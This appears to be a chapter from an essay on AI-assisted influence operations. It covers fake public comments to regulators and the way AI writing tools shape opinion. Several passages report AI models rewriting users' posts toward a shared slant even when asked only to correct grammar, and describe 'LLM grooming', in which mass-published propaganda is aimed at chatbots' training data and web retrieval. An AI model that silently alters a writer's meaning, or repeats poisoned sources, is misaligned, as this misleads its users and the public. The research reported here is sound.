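Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce content but did not solve the problem of distributing it. None of OpenAI's five cases at the time rated above Category Two. Its two cases from October 2026 rated Category Four and Category Five, and were the first it considered high-impact. Both got around the distribution problem by using people whom readers already had some reason to trust.

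The Russian campaign in Latin America operated through the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank led by an invented woman called Mia Clark. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. These employees wrote most of the centre's original content themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to help with internal reports, forged documents and scripts for fake recordings.

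The forgeries attracted the most attention. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, fact-checkers responded to a video that falsely accused the government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. A denial proves that officials took a rumour seriously, but it doesn't show how many people believed the rumour, and it can spread the rumour further. OpenAI's rating of five is therefore good evidence that the campaign got attention, but only weak evidence that it persuaded people.

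The Iranian operators pitched articles to real editors under seven invented names. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one outlet that accepted them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The articles appeared over about 15 months. The operators' own social media comments attracted little response. OpenAI said that both the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". AI made the work easier, but the Iranian campaign gained more from editors publishing its articles than from its batches of comments.

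The operator of the Central African campaign already had a station with listeners, Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded in 2017. Anthropic found that the widest authentic reach in its cases came from established outlets like this one. The campaign's rating of four is also harder to interpret, because broadcasting on its own side's station does not mean it won over an independent newsroom. Local news sites did carry some of the material, however.

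Another front organisation, the International Burke Institute, was less successful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website listed UNICEF as a partner, but UNICEF denied being one. Most of the institute's posts received few views, and OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

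### One propaganda site before and after AI

Few of the cases above can be compared with what the same operator could do without AI. A 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* by Morgan Wack and colleagues makes this comparison for DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. Afterwards it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. When Wack and colleagues showed Americans articles from before and after the change, the later ones were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

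DCWeekly could therefore expand without losing quality. The study cannot show that AI caused all the growth, because the site's owners may have invested more effort or money at the same time and there was no comparison site. Participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, so the study did not measure whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, reviewed several campaigns and also found that AI had helped them produce more content faster. They judged that the content remained low in quality and sophistication, contrary to what many researchers had expected. This is compatible with the DCWeekly result if quality was already low before the campaigns used AI. Propagandists may have used AI mostly to produce more of the same kind of content.

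### Writing for chatbots instead of people

Content that people don't read could still have an influence if chatbots draw on it. The Pravda network consists of well over a hundred websites that automatically republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites had few visitors, the group suspected that one aim was to get the articles into the training data of language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

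Such articles could reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A model may learn a false claim during training and repeat it without a source. Or the chatbot may search the web when someone asks a question, find one of the articles and summarise it. Removing a site from search results would stop the chatbot from finding its articles this way, but a model already trained on them could still repeat their claims.

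In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers, and some cited Pravda sites as sources. But NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article based on it. The 33% figure is therefore closer to how often chatbots fail when someone tries to elicit false claims than to how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

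Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. Only 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that few other sources covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and that the results did not show that the models had been successfully manipulated.

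If a resident asks a chatbot whether loose dogs are dangerous, its answer will draw on hospitals, newspapers and veterinary associations, and another thousand articles from an operator would hardly change it. If she asks why dog bites fell in her own park last year, the operator's articles may be the only sources. The explanation that chatbots repeat such articles because other sources are missing is therefore less reassuring for local questions than for widely covered ones. The articles may also have been published deliberately, even if the lack of other sources made them effective. Both studies tested chatbots from early or mid-2025, so their percentages may not apply to current ones.

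### Simulated campaigns

Orlando and colleagues simulated a social network in which every participant was a language model, with some acting as influence operators and others as ordinary users. In the simplest version, the operators shared a goal but did not know who else was working towards it. In the second, they knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also discussed strategy and voted on it.

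The agents' posts became more alike and their mutual support more synchronised as their teams became more organised. Most of the gain came from telling the agents who their teammates were. Teams told only this coordinated nearly as well as teams that deliberated and voted, so a person running a campaign might need to write very little of the plan.

This is reasonable evidence about AI agents, because a real swarm would use the same kind of program. The models may have learned the tactics from published accounts of earlier influence operations, but that would not make the tactics less useful. The simulated users' behaviour is not yet evidence of how people would respond, because simulated users have no neighbours or children to consider, and they were reacting to instructions and text that researchers had given them. A simulation with 100,000 agents would measure the behaviour of language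 models more precisely than one with 50, but it would not predict human behaviour any better. Its predictions about an audience would become evidence only if they matched what a real audience did.

### Three explanations for low reach

The simplest explanation for the campaigns' low reach is that the threat is weak. Like the Internet Research Agency, they had enough text but too few readers, and platforms remove fake accounts before they can build a following. The Iranian bylines support this explanation, because 15 months of work under seven names drew few visible reactions. So does IntelEye, which used an open model that no AI company could have switched off. If this explanation is right, campaigns that run undiscovered for a year should reach hardly more people than those that investigators stop within a week. Anthropic's cases are poor evidence for testing this, because it often bans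 operators while they are still preparing a campaign.

Others suspect that investigators catch only the clumsy campaigns. In 2023 researchers found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts, which they named fox8. They found it because some of its posts contained a chatbot's standard refusal, including the words "as an AI language model". An operator who deleted those posts would have escaped that search. This bias can be large. Suppose that 80 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and 20 are skilled, and that investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and 5% of the skilled ones. They would find 40 clumsy campaigns and one skilled one, and might conclude that skilled campaigns are much rarer than they are.

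There are some signs of more capable operators. In 2025 Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents described a system for monitoring public debate, building realistic personas and tailoring content to individuals. They also mentioned profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such operations. Such documents can describe what a company hopes to sell, and these included no independent measure of effect, so they are better evidence of what GoLaxy hoped to do than of a successful campaign that went undetected. OpenAI also notes that China's strategy for covert operations emphasises running Chinese models locally, which would leave no trace in an American company's records.

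The companies that publish these reports see only part of the activity, and they choose what to disclose. In April 2026 a journalist, not an AI company, exposed an American news site whose apparent AI "reporter" had emailed an interview request to an advocacy group. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reported links between the site and a consultancy it described as central to OpenAI's political operation. This is a single outlet's account, but it shows why a list of campaigns from AI companies would be incomplete even if their investigators caught every campaign on their own systems.

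Investigators could estimate how many campaigns go undetected by comparing the lists of campaigns that two organisations have found. Suppose a social media platform finds 40 campaigns, an AI company finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The company has found half of the platform's campaigns. If it has also found half of all campaigns, there are 60 in total, and ten are on neither list. This estimate is too low if clumsy campaigns are easier for both organisations to find, or if the organisations share tips, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the Kenyan case. Investigators could correct for some of this error by planting test accounts with the platform's consent and recording how many its staff discover.

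A large volume of posts might also do harm even when nobody likes, shares or believes them. The posts could crowd out a subject, as the 300 cheerful posts about the summer fair did, or make people doubt that anyone online is real. People have to see the posts for this to happen, so 8,913 articles on websites that nobody visits are unlikely to have either effect. A thousand accounts that comment under popular posts are more likely to, because those posts already have an audience. Readers may see the comments without reacting to them, leaving no engagement for investigators to count.

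Surveys could test this by asking people what they think their neighbours believe, whether they would say what they think themselves, and how many of the accounts they read are human. A platform that has found a campaign could remove it from randomly chosen communities a week before the others and compare survey answers, but it would have to justify leaving the fake accounts up elsewhere for that week. OpenAI and Anthropic instead report the numbers of articles, followers and reactions. By those measures, a campaign that convinced half a town to keep quiet would rate as Category One if its posts never left the town forum.

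## Public institutions that count voices

If forty residents email the parks office about loose dogs, officials assume many others feel the same way, because writing an email takes time and most people who agree won't bother. Government agencies, legislators and pollsters draw similar conclusions from public comments, letters, complaints and survey answers, but this reasoning works only while each response takes a person some effort.

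Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that many residents want to drop the lead rule. The chance of receiving at least forty emails is 60% if many do and 2% if few do. Receiving that many should then raise the officials' estimate to 77%. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that somebody will have AI agents send forty emails, whatever residents want. The estimate should then rise only to 15%. Even if every email is genuine, the officials lose most of the information because they can't tell that it is.

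Letters to a public institution used to show both how many people held a view and how much they cared. Letters from invented people make both measures unreliable. If real residents write with AI assistants, the count is still accurate, but a letter that took ten seconds doesn't show that its sender cared enough to spend half an hour writing.

### Inflated counts without AI

Fake comments overwhelmed a US agency before language models could write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster delivery. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

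A $4.2 million campaign for repeal produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. It was run through Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T and Comcast. The campaign hired companies to recruit supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all of them "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the attorney general's report, quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The campaign also paid for half a million letters to Congress. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021).

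On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names, and another 1.6 million came from a source investigators could not identify. The numbers of fake comments for and against repeal were therefore nearly equal, and the roughly four million other comments made up less than a fifth of the total. The FCC had proposed the repeal before it asked for comments, but the attorney general's report concluded that many of the fake comments gave the agency "cover" to go ahead.

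Haddad and Marcum (2026) showed in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* that a comment count could be inflated without fake comments. Most US agencies that invite comments on proposed rules use regulations.gov. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people or organisations it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its count of comments received. In July 2026, Haddad and Marcum submitted one comment on behalf of 999,999 entities on a land management proposal that had 310 comments, and by the next day the count was over a million.

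News outlets reported about 500,000 comments on a proposal to give political appointees more control over federal research grants. Regulations.gov counted 496,606, but only 164,654 were eventually published. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) worked out from archived copies of the site that the General Services Administration, which runs it, removed the question on 4 September and later relabelled the count. The agency did not correct the old totals, so a maintenance order for a single aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four published. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated this number, but they can't think of another explanation.

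Exploiting this flaw required only entering one number in a web form, without any AI. The exploit also exaggerated opposition that was already large. One analysis of the published comments on research grants found that about 95% opposed the change, according to the physics organisation AIP.

### Clean-air rules in California

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift households from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a consultant, had hired CiviClick, a self-described "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", to produce the emails. His lobbying firm's clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

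The headline of GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, overstates the evidence, since the article notes that nobody had established how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this case. He had earlier said that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4% of them would have had to send an email, which is plausible for people who have joined such campaigns before.

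The agency's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, the true share of false letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may well be atypical, since people who learn that someone has used their name have more reason to reply.

Insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and two changed votes would have reversed it. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. Klink has claimed credit for the result, but he is a consultant and doing so could help him win clients. The emails may have been decisive, but the evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of the other pressures.

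A similar dispute is under way in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people disowned emails sent in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a group opposed to phasing out gas water heaters claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

### Energy projects in New Mexico and Ohio

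New Mexico's attorney general examined all 17,419 comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, describes three patterns:

- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same letter in favour of the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which submitted one comment each.
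- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 addresses.
- One computer submitted 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials denied having written or authorised theirs.

If the first two groups don't overlap, only about 2,100 to 2,700 comments fall outside them. The comments in those groups could still be genuine. Nine thousand addresses with one comment each could belong to thousands of supporters who clicked on a form letter, and an environmental group could have forwarded its members' comments from a single office. But some residents had told reporters that comments supporting the project appeared under their names after they spoke to canvassers. Oracle acknowledged allegations about "a small number of submissions" and said that the project's website had passed on every comment, including hundreds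 from opponents. The attorney general did not say who was responsible or mention AI. He concluded that officials could not treat the flagged comments as a measure of public opinion until someone had verified them.

The developer of Crossroads Solar, a proposed solar farm in Ohio, found at least 34 opposing comments with apparently false names or addresses. A Canary Media reporter searched for all 34 commenters in voter records and a phone directory (*Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?*, 2026). Only one name matched a person in the stated town, and a message to the email address given for that person bounced. After removing false, anonymous and duplicate comments, the developer, which had an obvious interest in the result, counted 78% of the remaining commenters as supporters, but only 44% in the three townships where the project would be built.

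State regulators rejected the solar farm in March 2026. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that they acknowledged the suspicious comments but said there was substantial local opposition without them. The regulators relied heavily on resolutions from local governments. The last of these passed two to one, after one township trustee changed his mind. Opponents had spent months telling local officials that residents were against the project by ten to one, a figure that was later discredited under cross-examination.

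Discarding the fake comments would have changed little, because the regulators had mostly counted local governments instead of commenters. Invented names are less useful against that rule, but an operator has far fewer people to persuade. Three trustees who believe their neighbours are united may matter more than thousands of comments sent to the state. Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the Ohio comments.

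### Letters to legislators and answers to surveys

A 2020 experiment provides better evidence on whether officials can recognise AI-written letters. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Each email took a position on one of six issues, such as gun control. Overall, the reply rate was about two percentage points lower for the AI's emails. It was about four points lower on average for three of the issues, and there was little difference for the other three.

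Current models write much better than GPT-3 did, so even that small difference may have disappeared. But a reply is only a sign that somebody in the office thought a constituent wrote the letter, and the experiment did not test whether any legislator changed position. Replying can also expose a fraud. According to Takemura, two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

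AI agents could also distort the online surveys that officials might commission if they distrust their mail. In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College built an AI respondent that answered in line with an invented person's age, education and politics and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 false answers, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

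The calculation is less alarming than it sounds because those polls were nearly tied. In a poll of 1,500 people, 52 false answers would reduce a candidate's lead by about three and a half points, roughly the size of sampling error. But an operator could submit many more than 52. The study also tested what an AI respondent can do, not how many there are in real surveys. The weakness matters for norms because a published poll is one of the best ways to correct people's false impressions of what their neighbours think, and a corrupted poll would confirm those impressions instead.

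### Complaints from real people

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards people's complaints about banks, lenders and credit reports to the companies concerned. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Credit reporting was the subject of 88% of the 2025 complaints.

The bureau blames social media influencers, AI tools that file complaints for consumers, and credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute bad marks on their records. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies that credit reports contain many errors and that people are frustrated with the usual way of disputing them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

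Most of the complaints seem to concern real people. Companies confirmed that they had dealt with the named customer, and gave an explanation or some relief, in about 5.4 million cases, or 91% of the complaints the bureau sent them. They returned about 470,000 as suspected fraud, and one credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of these. But the confirmation is a weak test, because the large agencies keep files on most American adults and would recognise almost any name a credit repair firm submitted. It doesn't show that the customer wrote the complaint or that the complaint was justified.

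Companies provided non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, for 40% of credit reporting complaints, so many complaints probably had some basis. However, a company may sometimes delete a disputed entry because investigating it would cost more.

None of these figures measures how many complaints people wrote with AI. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026), an analysis by the fraud blogger Frank on Fraud, found that 59.3% of the complaint texts published for 2025 matched another complaint word for word, compared with 3.2% for 2015. Exact copies suggest that people shared templates, since a language model would tend to word each complaint differently. AI may therefore have contributed less to the increase than the bureau's explanation implies, or the AI-written complaints may be among the texts that have no match.

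In June 2026 the CFPB said that, without changes, it "cannot rely upon" the complaints as a reflection of what consumers experience. The number of complaints can become unreliable even if nearly all the people complaining are real, because the total doesn't distinguish two million people with a serious problem from two million who followed an influencer's instructions.

### Four ways to stop counting

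Institutions are starting to change how they treat the voices that reach them. Each change shifts access from some people to others.

| Response | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Give less weight to volume | Organisations with lawyers and experts | People whose main argument is that there are many of them |
| Demand proof of identity | People whose names others might misuse | People who lack a stable phone or address, or who fear being named |
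| Weigh reasons instead of numbers | Anyone with a fact that officials lack | People who can say that a rule hurts them but not why it is flawed |
| Ask a random sample of citizens | People who never write to officials | Organised groups and small minorities with a lot at stake |

American agencies can already give little weight to the volume of comments, because the law doesn't require them to consider how many they receive (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). Marcum and Paine also found that the number of published comments grew from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.5 million a year in 2016–2025. The Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. But if an AI worded every letter differently, the letters would be harder to group, and the agency would again have to do the most expensive part of its work.

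Ignoring volume also carries a political risk, because an official who dislikes the public's answer can dismiss it as fake. Operators can encourage this by submitting crude fake comments for the side they oppose. In New Mexico, 4,700 comments came from 17 addresses, and the resulting suspicion falls mainly on the project's opponents, whoever sent the comments. This tactic would take little effort, but there is no evidence that anyone planned it there.

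Proof of identity protects people from impersonation. Since August 2026, anyone who gives an email address with a comment to New Mexico's environment department gets a message asking them to confirm it or report fraud, according to the department's *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026). By then, people had reported only about 42 of the Project Jupiter comments as possibly fraudulent. Most people never look up what an agency has received in their name, so the message should uncover more cases. An operator can get around it by entering a stranger's name with an email address the operator controls.

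The CFPB's checks are stricter. It has introduced two-factor authentication and phone number verification, and it tells people to dispute errors with the credit reporting agency first. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) objects that the new warnings and declarations will deter people with genuine problems. A credit repair firm can train its staff to complete every step, while someone disputing one error from a borrowed phone may give up. The process could therefore be easiest for the firms that the bureau most wants to discourage. Identity checks also don't stop real people from sending letters that a hidden sponsor wrote (a later section covers identity systems for the internet at large).

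Officials could also hold organisations responsible for the numbers they claim. One reader of Haddad and Marcum's July post had examined filings from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments. He found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organisations. He suggested letting registered organisations upload their members' comments in bulk, because those with a reputation to protect try not to be caught lying. This would save officials a lot of work, but it would not help people who don't belong to an organisation.

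Weighing the reasons in comments makes it less important who wrote them. If someone writes that the proposed dog area floods every winter, the parks office can go and look, whether the writer is a resident, a lobbyist or an AI agent. Ten thousand copies of the same point count once. AI assistants may even widen access by helping people who know something useful but write poorly. However, a well-argued letter used to take effort to write. US agencies have to respond to significant objections, so someone running AI agents could delay a rule by submitting hundreds of different technical arguments, each plausible enough to need an answer. And a park regular who feels unsafe around loose dogs has no technical argument to offer, though the office needs to know about her fear.

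Random sampling removes the operator's main advantage, because the institution chooses whom to ask. If the parks office draws 400 residents from the electoral register and gets answers from all of them, the result will usually be within five percentage points of the true figure, however many emails agents have sent. The office would have to contact people by post or in person, since an open online survey would admit AI respondents like Westwood's. Citizens' assemblies also give a sample time to hear evidence and discuss it. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban the following year.

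Polling a sample gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate need. If 1% of residents use guide dogs, which loose dogs can attack or distract, a sample of 400 will include only about four of them, and the other 396 may outvote them without much thought. Agents can still influence what the 400 believe before anyone asks them. And if only one in ten people accepts the invitation to take part, those who do will tend to have free time and strong opinions, like the people who used to write letters.

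## Influence by AI agents without a campaign

Suppose 10,000 real people in a city write to its parks department about loose dogs. They sign their own names, and nobody has organised them. Each gets help with the wording, and this help slightly changes how much the letter seems to favour loose dogs on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who helps | Typical distortion of one letter | Distortion of the average letter |
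|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different friends | 10 points, in either direction | About 0.1 points |
| AI assistants that all use the same model | 2 points, always towards loose dogs | 2 points |

The friends' quirks mostly cancel, like the independent guesses about the length of a bridge. Across 10,000 letters, a 10-point distortion in each shrinks to about 0.1 points in the average (10 divided by the square root of 10,000). The model's two-point bias doesn't shrink, because every letter has it. Although a friend distorts a single letter five times as much as the model does, the model distorts the department's overall impression 20 times as much as the friends do. If people's views are spread evenly across the scale, a two-point shift moves about 200 letters from one side to the other.

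This is correlated influence, in which separate sources push in the same direction because they have something in common. Using several models would help only if their biases differed, and the evidence so far suggests those biases are often similar.

### What models do to people's posts

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested nine models from five families on 13 contested topics. They told each model to improve a post, or to draft one from an argument, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They scored how strongly the text supported one side before and after the model rewrote it. Models from different families shifted the texts in largely similar directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, since people would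 probably not post the others.

Some of this may come from positive wording rather than politics. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to five of the six subjects in one set, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The exception was atheism. A model's stated opinion is also an unreliable guide to how it edits. When asked directly, the models generally produced favourable statements about atheism, but their edits tended to turn posts against it.

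Readers form different impressions of people when they use AI to write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Each then received a version from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT and could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of these versions and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. Other people rated the writers without knowing which paragraphs involved AI. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and somewhat less angry when they used AI. They also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures. No two models significantly distorted impressions in opposite directions on any measure.

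Someone who reads a hundred AI-assisted letters may therefore think her neighbours are more certain, and more alike, than they are. Most writers did not want to seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group that AI tends to make writers seem that way, people did not edit more and were no less likely to prefer the AI's text.

A model may also make people sound less opinionated. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who had a model write much of the text. The researchers randomly decided who could use the model, but participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The British writers had given the model at least a rating of their position, and without one, a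 model may produce a balanced essay.

The same paper includes a better test of editing, which used 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. Human revisions were smaller and more varied. One student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

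A company can also create a shared bias through its instructions to a model. The social network X has a button that asks the Grok model to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half from each side. Grok's background claims supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. One guideline, which told the model to challenge "mainstream narratives", accounted for about 20 of those points, and without it the bias was no longer statistically significant. The audit was small, covered only one subject and used another language model as the judge. But the guideline applies to posts on any subject, so whoever wrote it may not have had abortion in mind.

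### How a small bias can grow

The 10,000 letters all went to one office. On a social network, people also read and answer one another, so a bias in one person's post can affect the next person's opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this by extending a standard model of opinion change. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, they move to a mixture of that original opinion and the opinions in the posts they read. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion x follows

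x(t + 1) = λ × x(0) + (1 − λ) × [m × x(t) + (1 − m) × ν]

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original opinion. AI rewrites every post, keeping a share m of the writer's position and replacing the rest with ν, the position the AI pulls posts towards. The AI acts like an extra neighbour who joins every conversation and never changes position.

Suppose the average opinion of loose dogs starts at 0.40, and λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. Rewriting everyone's first post would raise the average by only 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04. But people then respond to the altered posts, and AI rewrites their responses too. The average rises to 0.43 after one round and 0.46 after two, and eventually settles at 0.51. A community that leaned against loose dogs now leans slightly in favour. The final shift is the first bias multiplied by

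(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which is about 2.9 in this example. If people gave half the weight to their original opinions, the multiplier would be about 0.9, and the network would slightly reduce the bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, in which AI edited some users' posts. They based the edits on their measurements of Gemma. When 60% of users relied on AI, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the model favoured the smaller side.

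The 8.9 is the highest value across the settings tested, and a large multiple of a tiny bias can still be small. The simulation also assumes that these users let AI edit everything they post, and that readers never discount its wording. Real people can also leave the site and observe the subject for themselves. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its tool for improving posts, which was one of the paper's main examples. The model therefore shows how amplification could happen, but can't be used to predict how much there will be.

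### Assistants that suggest opinions

A writing assistant can change its user's opinions as well as their writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side, which influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

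Two later experiments with 2,582 people tested AI suggestions that completed their sentences on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That is roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as people moved after a conversation with a chatbot that was openly trying to persuade them. Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions moved. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper on these experiments, reports that warnings before or after the task did not reduce the effect. The information in the suggestions did not fully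 explain the effect.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. People who write with an assistant spend less effort searching their memories for ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it suggests. Suppose a resident types "Dogs in the park should" and the assistant suggests "be free to run". Even if she rejects the suggestion, she has spent the time thinking about freedom for dogs, and may never remember the day one knocked over her son.

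The researchers deliberately gave these assistants a strong bias and measured opinions soon afterwards. Ordinary assistants usually have weaker biases, but people use them for years. The experiments don't show whether the effect of a weak bias would build up over that time or whether users would get used to the bias.

### Habits that spread from models to people

The best evidence that language models' habits spread outside chats concerns vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis which found that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, had probably passed through a language model. But an author can paste in a chatbot's words without learning to use them, so this figure doesn't show that people's own vocabulary has changed.

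*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined unscripted speech in podcasts. It compared words that ChatGPT overused with a mix of other words whose popularity had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. It later fell to 15% below the prediction, as newer models came out and people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than predicted. People can evidently drop a habit they notice, but they are less likely to notice a slight political slant than an odd word.

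In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. People also pick up words from friends, whose vocabularies differ, but millions of people talk to the same few models.

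Standards of judgement may change in a similar way. One analysis found that AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce its results. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because reviewers who rely on it may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as having less time. But researchers who want to be published could still start writing for the new criteria, which would change the conference's norms without any decision by its organisers.

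### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a forum like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. In its first days, agents appeared to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. The agents' activity resembled people's in several ways. A few posts drew huge discussions while most drew hardly any, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But while a Reddit discussion with twice as many comments has about twice as many upvotes, a Moltbook discussion with twice as many comments had only about 1.7 times as many. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the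 launch, then fell by more than 90%.

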